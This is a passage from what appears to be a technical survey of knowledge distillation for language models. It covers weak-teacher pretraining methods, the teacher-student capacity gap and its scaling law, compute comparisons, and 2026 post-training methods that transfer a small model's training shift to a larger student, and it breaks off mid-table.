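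For the version with data selection, Rawat and colleagues chose text for the teacher phase that was difficult but still learnable. They scored each passage with a copy of the teacher saved at step 26,000, because the finished teacher had already trained on the text and its losses would be misleadingly low. A passage's score was the median of its token losses, with the loss set to zero for any token outside the teacher's ten most likely choices. This kept garbled or unpredictable text from ranking highly. Using the highest-scoring passages in the teacher phase raised the few-shot average by another 0.3 points. They did not try the selected text without a teacher, so the selection might help plain training just as much.

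### Late-to-Early Training

Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Late-to-Early Training*, also use a small model at the start of training, but they don't use its predictions. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a vector, called a hidden state. Their method, LET, trains the student's third layer to produce hidden states that point in the same direction as those from the teacher's last layer. For hidden states $h_S$ and $h_T$, the loss is

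$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}-\lambda\,\frac{h_S\cdot h_T}{\|h_S\|\,\|h_T\|}$$

where λ starts at 0.1 and falls to zero over the first 1,500 steps, about a fifth of the run. If the two vectors differ in length, interpolation resizes the student's to match.

In logit distillation, the teacher changes the target for the next token, so its mistakes enter the student's predictions directly. In LET, the observed text remains the only target for the output, so the arguments about noisy targets don't apply. The teacher's signal reaches only the first three layers, and the later layers can correct whatever the teacher got wrong. When the teacher was matched to the student's last layer instead, perplexity rose after the matching stopped. LET's results are evidence that early guidance from a small model can help, but they aren't evidence that training on the small model's probabilities helps.

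The students had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters and trained on about 20 billion tokens of the Pile. Their teachers were public SmolLM2 models with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The scores are averages over nine tests. The last two columns leave out BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the smaller plain model scored below 50%.

| Method | 1.4B | 7B | 1.4B without BoolQ | 7B without BoolQ |
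|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 41.6 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.3 |
| Reverse distillation | 41.4 | 42.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 |
| SALT | 42.9 | 44.7 | 41.7 | 43.2 |
| LET | 43.6 | 45.5 | 41.9 | 44.2 |

With two thirds of the training steps, LET scored higher than the fully trained plain models (42.5 and 43.9). LET added less than 2% to the total training time. Keeping the teacher for 3,000 steps instead of 1,500 gave better results early on but worse ones at the end. Qin et al. and Lee et al. found the same pattern with logits.

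LET's lead over SALT is less certain. Zhao and colleagues did not tune SALT, whose settings came from a different training objective. More than half of LET's lead on the 1.4B model comes from BoolQ, and scores on several of the other tests are close to chance because 20 billion tokens is very little training for models of this size.

The teachers were also weak only in size. The SmolLM2 models had trained on trillions of tokens, and the 1.7B one was almost certainly better than a 7B model trained on 20 billion tokens. When Zhao and colleagues used GPT-2 as the teacher, an older model trained on much less text, LET lowered the 1.4B student's average from 41.6 to 40.7 with GPT-2 small and to 41.1 with GPT-2 medium. The experiments therefore support learning from a small, well-trained model much more than learning from a poor one.

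### Why reverse distillation failed here

Reverse distillation lowered the scores in both sets of experiments, but Lu and Liu found small gains, mostly in perplexity on unfamiliar text, when they kept weak teachers throughout training at α = 0.2. The experiments differed in the teacher's weight and temperature, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

Raising the distillation weight can by itself turn a gain into a loss. A 0.7B teacher barely helped Lu and Liu's student at α = 0.2, but the parabola in the previous section predicts that perplexity would be about 6% worse at SALT's weight of 0.667.

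But weight doesn't explain the size of the failure. In Rawat and colleagues' experiment, reverse distillation made the student's perplexity 22% worse than the plain model's, while the teacher's was only 9% worse, so even a perfect copy of the teacher would have done better. The student still predicted the next token correctly more often than its teacher, so its main problem was the probabilities it assigned.

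The likely cause is the temperature. Rawat and colleagues raised the teacher's probabilities to the power 0.25 and rescaled them, which is equivalent to using a temperature of 4, the same temperature that gave *gravel* 16% in the tea example. Unlike Hinton and colleagues, they did not apply the same temperature to the student, so it learned to reproduce the distorted probabilities. SALT's student could unlearn them during plain training after step 36,000, but the student in reverse distillation had no such phase.

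(The reported losses make it doubtful that the teacher was really flattened. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a temperature of 4 would normally move nearly all of the teacher's probability to absurd continuations. The student would then give likely tokens only about a third of their proper probability, and its loss would rise by about 1.1 instead of 0.2. A temperature of 0.25, which sharpens the distribution, would fit the losses better. It would also distort the student's probabilities.)

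Zhao and colleagues copied these settings, so their failed experiments aren't independent evidence against a constant weight. In the 7B case, the student did worse than with plain training even though its teacher was probably the better model, which again suggests that the settings were to blame more than the teacher's weakness. Lee and colleagues' gain at a constant α of 0.5 shows that training with a moderately weak teacher until the end can be harmless, at least in small models.

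None of these studies separates the effect of weight from that of timing. SALT applies a weight of 0.667 for 36,000 of 208,000 steps, an average of 0.115 over the whole run. A direct test would train four students with the same teacher at a temperature of 1:

- α = 0.667 for the first 36,000 steps, then 0
- α = 0.115 throughout
- α = 0 until the last 36,000 steps, then 0.667
- α = 0.667 throughout

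The first three students give the teacher the same total weight, so any difference among them would come from timing. The second and fourth differ only in weight. Repeating the fourth with SALT's temperature would show how much of the failure came from the distorted probabilities. Each version and a plain baseline would need several seeds, because the gains are about as small as the noise between runs. If the noise argument is right, the first student should do best and the third worst, since a teacher introduced late adds its errors when the student has the least to gain from it and the least time left to correct them.

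## When a stronger teacher hurts and when plain training wins

In practice there is a capacity gap: past some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse. The noise argument doesn't account for this, because it implies that a teacher is always better when its probabilities are closer to the truth. Distillation also takes extra computation, because the teacher has to process every token the student trains on. Comparisons at equal tokens leave this computation out, although it could be used to train the student on more text.

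### The capacity gap

Much of the early work on the gap concerned image recognition. As Busbridge and colleagues recount, Cho and Hariharan found in 2019 that stopping the teacher's training early reduced the problem, and Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed in 2020 to distill through networks of intermediate size. Early stopping makes a teacher worse without making it smaller, so the teacher's size can't be the only cause.

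In *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024) compared two GLM-4 teachers, with 9 and 32 billion parameters. They trained five students on 100 billion tokens each, finetuned them, and averaged each student's scores over eight English and Chinese tests.

| Student | No teacher | 9B teacher | 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330M | 32.6 | 32.1 | 31.6 |
| 670M | 33.6 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
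| 1.9B | 37.7 | 38.3 | 37.9 |
| 3.8B | 42.0 | 44.9 | 42.9 |
| 6.8B | 44.9 | 48.0 | 47.4 |

Four of the five students had lower average scores with the larger teacher, but these averages are noisy. When Peng and colleagues stored up to 50 of the 9B teacher's probabilities per token instead of 20, the 1.9B student's average rose from 38.2 to 39.6, entirely because of two exams on which such small models score near chance. Only the 3.8B student's drop of 2.0 points with the larger teacher exceeds that 1.4-point rise.

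### Why a better teacher can be worse to learn from

One explanation is that the student can't represent what the teacher has learned. Busbridge and colleagues prove that this can produce a capacity gap in a simple form of kernel regression. In their setup, the target function is a weighted sum of patterns. A larger model can use more of these patterns, but every model has a limit on the overall size of its weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares.

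Suppose the truth contains four patterns, each in an amount of 1, the limit is 1.2, and the student can use only the first two. The student copies the teacher's amounts for those two patterns.

| Patterns the teacher can use | Amount of each | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.28 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 2.32 |

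The teacher makes room for the third and fourth patterns by shrinking the two that its student can use. The result depends on the size limit. If the teacher could add patterns without shrinking the others, the student would stop improving but would not get worse. Language models have no such explicit limit, so the proof shows one way a gap can arise but does not show that it arises this way in practice.

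Busbridge and colleagues also produced the gap in small neural networks. In their task, a marker points to one digit in a row. If the digit is 0, the answer is the marker's position. Otherwise, the network has to find the same digit elsewhere in the row. As they widened the teacher, a student with 256 units per layer improved and then got worse. Training a teacher of fixed width on more examples had a similar effect, so the teacher's size was not the only cause here either.

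A student might also be able to represent the teacher's function but not train long enough to learn it. Busbridge and colleagues include this in the gap, which they describe as a difference in learning capacity, not just size. If too little training were the main problem, longer training should let a student benefit from stronger teachers. Their fitted formula, explained below, doesn't clearly support this. For a student with 198 million parameters, it puts the best teacher's loss at about 1.9 when the student trains on 4 billion tokens and about 2.2 when it trains on 128 billion, so the best teacher is weaker for the longer run. For students with at least a billion parameters, they report that the best teacher's loss falls slightly between 250 billion and 16 trillion tokens.

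The last explanation is that a strong teacher's predictions become too sharp to add information. A teacher that gives the observed token 99% probability provides nearly the same target as the text does. This can explain why a gain disappears, but it can't easily explain harm, because nearly identical targets should give about the same result as plain training. If sharpness were the problem, a higher temperature should also help, but a temperature of 1 was best even for Busbridge and colleagues' 7.75-billion-parameter teacher. Peng and colleagues got similar results at every temperature from 0.05 to 2 and mostly worse ones at 5 and 10.

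The measurements fit the first explanation best. The KL divergence between student and teacher grew each time the teacher improved, and small students matched the teacher least well where the teacher was most confident. The teachers' confidence was justified, since it differed from their accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points on average. A small student apparently can't distinguish the contexts that warrant that much confidence from those that don't.

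### A formula for the student's loss

Busbridge and colleagues fitted a scaling law to 697 distillation runs to predict when distillation is worthwhile. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Every student trained at α = 1, on different text from its teacher. Some runs varied the student's size and training tokens with a fixed teacher, some varied the teacher with a fixed student, and the rest varied both.

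The student's loss $L_S$ depends on its number of parameters $N_S$, its training tokens $D_S$ and the teacher's loss $L_T$:

$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{a}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{b}}\right)^{g}$$

- $L_T$ is the level the student would reach if it copied its teacher perfectly. Everything after it is the student's excess loss.
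- $1/L_T^{c_0}$ makes the excess grow as the teacher improves. The fitted $c_0$ is 2.55.
- The middle bracket compares the teacher with $\tilde L_S$, the loss the same student would reach by plain training on the same number of tokens. When the teacher is much better than that, the bracket is close to 1. When the teacher is as weak as the plain student or weaker, it is close to 0, and the student ends up near its teacher's level.
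- The last bracket is the limit set by the student's size and data. With the fitted values, the size term is hundreds of times larger than the data term in typical cases, so extra tokens act almost entirely through $\tilde L_S$.

The published coefficients give the following losses for a 198-million-parameter student trained on 128 billion tokens. Plain training would reach 2.48.

| Teacher's loss | Student's excess | Student's loss |
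|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.01 | 2.61 |
| 2.4 | 0.08 | 2.48 |
| 2.2 | 0.25 | 2.45 |
| 2.0 | 0.47 | 2.47 |
| 1.8 | 0.70 | 2.50 |

When the teacher's loss falls from 2.2 to 2.0, the excess grows by 0.22, which more than cancels the improvement. The formula fits the measured losses to within about 1%, or 0.025 here, which is about as large as the differences between the last few rows, so it is uncertain exactly which teacher is best. But Busbridge and colleagues also observed the rise in the student's loss directly in their runs, so it is not just a product of the formula.

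Some of the measured students reached a lower loss than their teachers, which the formula rules out because its excess is always positive. This happened with teachers of up to 2.7 billion parameters, when the student was larger than the teacher and had enough compute. With still more tokens, the students' loss rose again until it matched the teacher's, as we would expect of students that can represent their teachers exactly. Busbridge and colleagues say that this ability explains where such students end up, but not why they do better along the way. The dip below the teacher's loss is presumably small, since the formula fits so closely without it.

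A student could outperform a weak teacher and still do no better than it would have with plain training. For a student with 1.82 billion parameters and 36 billion training tokens, distillation beat plain training only with some of the teachers trained on the largest compute budget, about 2.5 times the student's. Teachers trained on the next-largest budget, slightly less than the student's, gave no improvement over plain training.

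### Why plain training catches up

The advantage of distillation shrinks as the student trains for longer. For the same 198-million-parameter student and a teacher with a loss of 2.0, the formula gives:

| Student's training tokens | Plain training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2.79 | 2.54 |
| 128 billion | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Unlimited | 2.38 | 2.41 |

With unlimited text, plain training finds the best solution the student can represent. Distillation matches this only if the teacher is exactly right for the student. Otherwise, the teacher's errors or the capacity gap between the two models limit the student. Plain training takes longer to catch up with distillation when the student is larger, so larger students benefit from a teacher over longer runs.

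Peng and colleagues' longest runs seem to conflict with this. After 500 billion tokens, their 3.8B student averaged 53.7 with the 9B teacher and 50.2 without it, a larger gain than early in training. But 500 billion tokens is not an especially long run for a model of that size, and the formula also predicts a slightly lower loss with a good teacher at that point, 1.98 compared with 2.00.

Busbridge and colleagues next counted the whole cost. If the budget has to cover the teacher's training and the teacher serves only one student, plain training gives a lower loss at the same total compute, except at very large budgets, where the two are about equal. If the teacher already exists, distillation can be much cheaper. A 500-million-parameter student needs about three quarters of the compute of plain training to reach a loss of 2.4, and a 10-billion-parameter student needs about half to reach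 2.2. (The paper labels these figures as including the teacher's training, which would contradict its main finding, so the label is probably a mistake.)

The advantage disappears when the goal is the lowest loss a student of that size can reach. For that case, they suggest distilling first and then switching to plain training, as SALT does, but they did not test this.

### Where the formula and Lu and Liu disagree

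The formula always puts the student's loss above the teacher's, so it implies that a teacher no better than the plain student must do harm. Lu and Liu found that an equal teacher improved in-domain perplexity by 1.0%. The results differ mainly because Lu and Liu used a mixing weight of α = 0.4, while the formula describes α = 1. At α = 1 their equal teacher did harm, as the formula implies. It made perplexity about 6% worse, while the formula predicts about 3% worse for a student of that size and training.

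Busbridge and colleagues tested other weights and concluded that pure distillation is a reliable default. The student's loss hardly changed for α above 0.5, and lower weights were better only with particularly weak teachers. But every teacher in that test had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Lu and Liu's teachers range from about 1 token per parameter to more than 400, and include many more that are worse than the student. With their 3.8B and 8.0B teachers trained on at least 80 billion tokens, pure distillation was at most 1.2 percentage points worse in-domain than the best weight, but with their weakest teacher it was 66 points worse.

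Lu and Liu found that the formula's rule that only the teacher's loss matters held in-domain but not elsewhere. The scaling-law study measured loss only on held-out text from the training corpus, so those measurements could not have shown this exception. Most of the study's benchmark scores followed the loss closely, but a model can do well on those benchmarks without being good at code or at text in other languages.

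In-domain, Lu and Liu's pure-distillation results look like the flat part of the curve just before the capacity gap. Training the 8.0B teacher on 300 billion tokens instead of 80 billion lowered its perplexity from 8.4 to 6.8, but raised the student's gain only from 3.7% to 3.9%. The formula predicts that the best teacher for a student like theirs has a loss about 0.5 below that of plain training. The 8.0B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens has a loss 0.58 below, so a still stronger teacher might have started to hurt the student.

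### What the same compute would buy

For a model with $N$ parameters, a forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per token and a training step about $6N$. A teacher with $N_T$ parameters therefore raises the cost of training a student with $N_S$ parameters by a fraction of

$$\frac{2N_T}{6N_S}=\frac{N_T}{3N_S}$$

For Lu and Liu's 1.7B student, running the teacher adds 14% to the training compute with a 0.7B teacher, 33% with a teacher of equal size, 75% with a 3.8B teacher and 157% with an 8.0B teacher. With the same total compute, plain training could process 57, 67, 87 or 128 billion tokens, respectively, instead of 50 billion.

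Lu and Liu's plain 1.7B models reached in-domain perplexities of 12.2 after training on 50 billion tokens, 11.5 after 80 billion, 11.2 after 100 billion and 10.2 after 300 billion. Interpolating between these runs gives a rough estimate of how much the extra text would help. The table compares this estimate with distillation from the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, at the best α for each measure.

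| Teacher | Extra compute | In-domain gain, more text | In-domain gain, distillation | Out-of-distribution gain, more text | Out-of-distribution gain, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | 14% | about 1.5% | 0.9% | about 2% | 4.4% |
| 1.7B | 33% | about 3.4% | 3.3% | about 5% | 7.6% |
| 3.8B | 75% | about 6.5% | 4.3% | about 9% | 7.4% |
| 8.0B | 157% | about 10% | 4.0% | about 13% | 7.2% |

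In-domain, training on more text is a better use of compute than distillation, although the difference for the 1.7B teacher is too small to mean much. Teachers trained on only 50 billion tokens do worse. The equal teacher improves the student by 1.0% for the same 33% of extra compute, less than a third of what more text would give. The large teachers are the least efficient because the compute they need grows with their size while the student's gain levels off.

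Outside the training distribution, the two smaller teachers work better. They take little compute to run and were trained on six times as much text as the student. Busbridge and colleagues also recommend a small teacher trained on far more text than usual when the teacher's forward passes are the main use of compute, because it provides the same loss with less compute per token.

The estimate is rough, especially for out-of-distribution text, where it uses the average perplexity while Lu and Liu average the percentage gains. It also favors distillation because it leaves out the six runs needed to find the best α for each teacher and the compute used for the teachers. The 1.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens took six times as much compute as the plain student. That teacher is the same size as the student and much better, with a perplexity of 10.2 compared with the student's 11.8, so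 anyone who had it could use it instead.

### When the teacher is already paid for

The comparison applies only when more text is available. When it isn't, using compute on a teacher makes more sense. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, distillation helped several times as much when the student had to train on the same text repeatedly. Distillation also makes more sense when the teacher already exists and several students can use its predictions. The teacher then processes the text once, and each further student takes little more compute than plain training.

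Storing the teacher's probabilities is the main obstacle. Peng and colleagues estimated that a full set for 100 billion tokens, with a vocabulary of about 150,000, would take 58.6 petabytes. They reduced this to about 15 terabytes by keeping only the most likely tokens at each position, stopping when these covered 95% of the probability or when they had kept 100.

Truncation sets the target for every discarded token to zero. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, keeping only the 128 largest probabilities raised the student's loss by 0.11 at α = 1. At α = 0.7, the loss was within 0.01 of the loss with full distributions, presumably because the observed tokens restored some probability to the discarded ones. Peng and colleagues saw little effect from truncation even when they kept only the teacher's top choice, but they measured benchmark accuracy, and a multiple-choice score can miss overconfidence.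 Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained on top choices alone were badly overconfident.

Peng and colleagues' first recipe, pure distillation from the 9B teacher, improved the 1.9B student's average by only 0.6 points, while a constant α of 0.9 improved it by 1.4. Lowering α steadily from 1 to 0 gave an average of 39.2, compared with 38.1 for raising it from 0 to 1, which agrees with the evidence for using a teacher early. The best schedule kept α at 1 and the learning rate at its highest for most of training, then lowered both during the last 1%. It reached 40.7, compared with 38.2 for plain training with the same learning-rate schedule, but much of that gain came from the two noisy exams.

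Peng and colleagues also tried to avoid the teacher's extra forward passes. A model computes its probabilities for every token during its own pretraining, so a laboratory can save them as it goes. Another advantage is that the model makes these predictions before it trains on the text, so it can't have memorized the text unless it is repeated. They trained a new 9B model on 400 billion tokens, saved 180 terabytes of its truncated probabilities, and used them to train 1.9B students on 100 billion tokens.

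| Saved probabilities | α | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 0 | 37.7 |
| From the teacher's first 100B tokens | 1 | 29.8 |
| From its last 100B tokens | 1 | 36.3 |
| From its last 100B tokens, at most 50 per position | 0.1 | 37.9 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that even an unfinished teacher can help, but a gain of 0.2 points is well within the noise of these tests. The harm at α = 1 is easier to trust, and for the last 100 billion tokens it is surprising. The teacher was nearly five times the student's size and by then had read at least three times as much text. Lu and Liu's 8.0B teacher, trained on 300 billion tokens, improved a similar student at α = 1. Peng and colleagues blame noise in the unfinished teacher's predictions. Truncation may have added to the problem. They describe these predictions as more uniform than those of a finished model, so cutting them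 to 100 tokens would discard more of the probability.

They advise using a finished teacher when training a single model. For a family of models, they suggest training the largest first, saving its probabilities as it trains, and using those from the later part of its training to train the smaller ones.

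## Transferring what a weak model learned in training instead of its predictions

A student trained to match a weak teacher's predictions is also trained to match the teacher's mistakes. The pretraining recipes limit the damage by giving the teacher a low weight or dropping it early. In 2026, several research groups tried to leave the mistakes out instead. They took the difference between a small model before and after some training and applied it to a larger model. Mistakes that both versions of the small model make cancel out.

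All of this work concerns post-training, when a pretrained language model learns to follow instructions or solve problems. The students are therefore capable from the start, as in weak-to-strong generalization.

### On-policy distillation

These methods build on on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the training text:

1. The student answers a problem, sampling one token at a time.
2. The teacher reads the answer and gives its own next-token probabilities at every position.
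3. A training step moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, usually by minimizing the reverse KL divergence.

The teacher corrects the student in contexts the student produces, including those that follow the student's mistakes. But the teacher is the only target, as in pure distillation (α = 1), so there is no true next token to limit the teacher's errors.

Training a student to match a weaker teacher's predictions can make the student worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation from this teacher lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 56.7% to about 50%.

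### Going past the teacher

The idea of using a difference between models is older than these methods. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, added the difference between a small model's logits after and before training to a larger model's logits while the larger model generated text. This steered the larger model without training it. In February 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, rewrote on-policy distillation with a third model, the reference. Adding and subtracting the reference's log-probabilities changes nothing, so minimizing the reverse KL divergence is the same as maximizing

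$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_T}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

where the average is over tokens the student samples. The first term rewards tokens that the teacher favors more than the reference does. The second penalizes moving away from the reference. Yang and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor λ, which changes the best logits for the student to

$$z_{\text{ref}}+\lambda\,(z_T-z_{\text{ref}})$$

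At λ = 1, the student's target is the teacher. At λ = 1.25, the target is a quarter further in the same direction. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation, or ExOPD.

Yang and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-4B, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family of open models, as both the student and the reference. The teacher was a copy trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. On four sets of competition problems, the student averaged 15.4% before distillation and the teacher averaged 46.0%. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's average to 46.5%, and ExOPD raised it to 48.0%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought the teacher to only 46.9%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the student's lead. Training could become unstable at λ =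 1.5, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then exploits tokens whose reward is mistakenly large.

The teachers in these experiments were at least as large as their students. But when a 4B model taught a 1.7B one, ExOPD worked better with the teacher's earlier version as the reference than with the student. The change that training made to one model was apparently a cleaner signal than the difference between two unrelated models.

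### Adding the shift to the student's own predictions

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, published in July, turned the approach of Liu and colleagues into a training method for weak teachers, W2S-OPD. It builds an artificial teacher from three frozen models: the student's own starting version (the base) and two smaller models, one better than the other. The target logits are

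$$z_{\text{target}}=z_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{better}}-z_{\text{worse}})$$

Here α scales the shift and is not the mixing weight. The student then learns from this target by on-policy distillation.

Suppose the base model gives two tokens logits of 3 and 1, so the first token has a probability of 88%. Both weak models give them logits of 1 and 2, so their probability for the first token is 27%. Copying either weak model would lower the student's probability to 27%. But the difference between the weak models' logits is zero, so the target stays at 88%.

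If training had raised the better model's first logit from 1 to 2, that model would give the first token only 50%, but at α = 1 the target logits would be 4 and 1, which give that token 95%. The method can also do harm, because the subtraction can't remove a mistake that the small model learned during this training. If training had instead raised the second logit from 2 to 3, the target logits would be 3 and 2, and the student's probability for the first token would fall to 73%.

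Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the student and tried three kinds of pair. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student at the start, 8B | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4B model before reinforcement learning | 14.9 | 54.8 |
| 4B model after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Student, ordinary on-policy distillation from the trained 4B model | 46.5 | 58.7 |
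| Student, W2S-OPD: 4B after minus before | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| Student, W2S-OPD: plain 4B minus plain 0.6B | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| Student, W2S-OPD: 4B with a correct hint minus 4B with a wrong one | 18.4 | 58.7 |

W2S-OPD beat ordinary distillation over a wide range of α, though each step took 20% longer. However, the large gain in mathematics came from a 4B teacher that was smaller than the student but, after reinforcement learning, far better at these problems.

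The gains are much smaller in the last two rows, which test sources that are worse than the student. Part of the 6-point gain from the two plain models might also come from sharper predictions. A larger model often gives a higher probability than a smaller one to a token they both favor, so the difference between their logits can further raise the probability of the student's top choice. Yu and colleagues sampled every answer at a temperature of 1, where a sharper distribution leads to fewer errors from sampling unlikely tokens. Sampling from the original student at a lower temperature would show how much of the gain this explains.

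### The shift as a reward

There is a theoretical reason to expect a small model's shift to suit a larger one. Suppose reinforcement learning gives an answer $y$ the reward $r(y)$ and applies a KL penalty of strength β to keep the model near its starting point. The best possible trained model then satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(y)}{p_{\text{before}}(y)}=\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z$$

where $Z$ is the same for every answer to a given problem. The ratio therefore contains the reward, and whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the size of the model that wrote it.

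For example, suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β = 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4. This raises a small model's accuracy from 10% to 45%. Multiplying a larger model's odds by the same factor raises its accuracy from 60% to 92%, even though the small model is still less accurate after training than the larger model was at the start.

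Real training only approximates this. It stops before the optimum, and the reinforcement learning behind Yu and colleagues' 4B teacher used no KL penalty. The small model also gets rewards only for the kinds of answers it writes, so its shift may carry little information on text that only a larger model would produce.

Feng and colleagues based Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD), also from July 2026, on this argument. The student writes answers and is rewarded at every token with the log-ratio of the probabilities from the small model's two versions, with a penalty for moving away from its own starting point. In the ideal case, this training has the same solution as W2S-OPD, with α equal to one divided by the penalty's weight. Their main pair was a 1.5B model before and after reinforcement learning, which had raised its score from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024 and from 24.0% to 37.5%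 on AIME 2025.

| Student | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The second and third students were better than the trained teacher before they learned from it, so this is the clearest evidence that transferring the shift from a teacher's training can help a student even when imitating the teacher would hurt it. The tests are small (5 points on AIME is one and a half problems), but all six scores rose.

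An alternative to Direct-OPD is to run reinforcement learning on the student itself. For the 7B student, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 320 hours. The same number of steps on a 1.5B model took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs, and transferring what it learned to the student took another 4 hours on 8 GPUs. From 600 steps on, the students trained by transfer were more accurate than the directly trained model at a comparable elapsed time.

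The method needs careful tuning. When Feng and colleagues let Qwen3-1.7B write 6,000 tokens per answer during training instead of 2,000, it averaged 45.6% on the two tests instead of 48.8%. They suspect that the small models' log-ratio becomes large but meaningless late in a long answer, on text that neither version would have written. The best penalty also differed between teacher-student pairs, and a higher average reward didn't reliably mean higher accuracy.

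### Letting a verifier decide

A shift contains only the improvements that the small model found. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, published in September, therefore kept reinforcement learning on the student and used the shift only to speed it up. (Their method, OPRD, is unrelated to reverse distillation in pretraining.)

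At each token, the verifier's verdict on the answer produces a gradient on the student's logits. OPRD splits this gradient into a part along the teacher's shift and a part perpendicular to it, then multiplies the first part by 1.5 and leaves the second unchanged. If the shift points along the first axis, a gradient of (2, 1) becomes (3, 1), and a gradient of (−2, 1) becomes (−3, 1), which moves the student away from the teacher faster. The verdict therefore still determines whether the student moves toward or away from the teacher along that axis. Early in training, Park and colleagues use a smaller multiplier for gradients that point against the shift, because the student's first attempts are unreliable.

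They trained 8B students with 4B teachers on mathematics and logic puzzles, a 14B student with an 8B teacher on code, and a 7B student with a 3B teacher on visual tasks that require tools. The trained students' scores are averages over five points during training, so they reflect how quickly the students learned as well as their final quality.

| Model or method | Mathematics | Puzzles | Code | Visual tasks |
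|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 | 67.7 |
| Student at the start | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 54.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 64.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| Both losses combined | 44.0 | 44.4 | 36.3 | 64.7 |
| OPRD | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 67.5 |

Distillation improved quickly and then leveled off near the teacher's level, while OPRD kept improving. On one type of puzzle, a half-trained teacher with 29% accuracy brought its OPRD student to about 88%. The shift itself seems to matter. OPRD's updates are larger than ordinary ones, which could speed up training regardless of their direction, but amplifying the gradient along the direction of ordinary distillation helped less.

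Park and colleagues also compared OPRD with the two July methods on AIME 2024 and two puzzles. OPRD averaged 60.8, W2S-OPD 49.2, ordinary distillation 45.7 and Direct-OPD 37.8. OPRD has an advantage because it learns from checked answers and the other three don't. Direct-OPD's low score is also doubtful, because the method has the same ideal target as W2S-OPD. The gap between them probably comes from the settings, which Park and colleagues took from the original papers instead of tuning them for these tasks.

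OPRD can fail in two ways. First, if all of a student's attempts at a problem get the same reward, there is no gradient to amplify. This happened with a 1.7B student whose puzzle answers were mostly invalid, and it stayed below 20% while ordinary distillation reached 40.5%. Second, the shift can contain side effects of training. On another puzzle, reinforcement learning had made the teacher's answers much shorter, and OPRD's student learned to write short answers too and got stuck at 52.5%. Measuring the shift from a later checkpoint, after most of the shortening, raised this to 89.5%.

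### Does a small model's direction suit a larger one?

Other researchers have since tested this with larger differences in size. *Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a Qwen3-4B teacher that reinforcement learning had improved from 24.8% to 56.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Direct-OPD beat ordinary distillation for all three students, scoring 54.0% against 51.0% at 8B, 57.6% against 56.2% at 14B and 56.0% against 51.2% at 30B. But with Direct-OPD the students all ended within about 2 points of the teacher, although the largest had more than seven times as many parameters. The teacher's performance evidently still limits students that start far below it on the task.

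Hou and colleagues also found that some parts of the shift are more useful to the student than others. They compared the first and second halves of the teacher's training. If a token's logit rose by 1 in each half, relative to the alternatives, the halves agree. If it rose by 4 and then fell by 2, the total is the same but the halves conflict. Weighting the reward by this agreement, so that it was reduced where the halves disagreed and removed where they pointed in opposite directions, added another 1.6 to 2.2 points. Randomly reassigning the weights to other positions made the 8B student worse than using no weights, so the agreement contains information about where to trust the teacher.

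Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*. They transferred the differences between many pairs of models to Qwen3-8B, which initially scored 18.4% on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Better model | Worse model | Gap between them | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | +26.8 |
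| Qwen3-4B after finetuning | Qwen3-4B | 18.2 | +18.2 |
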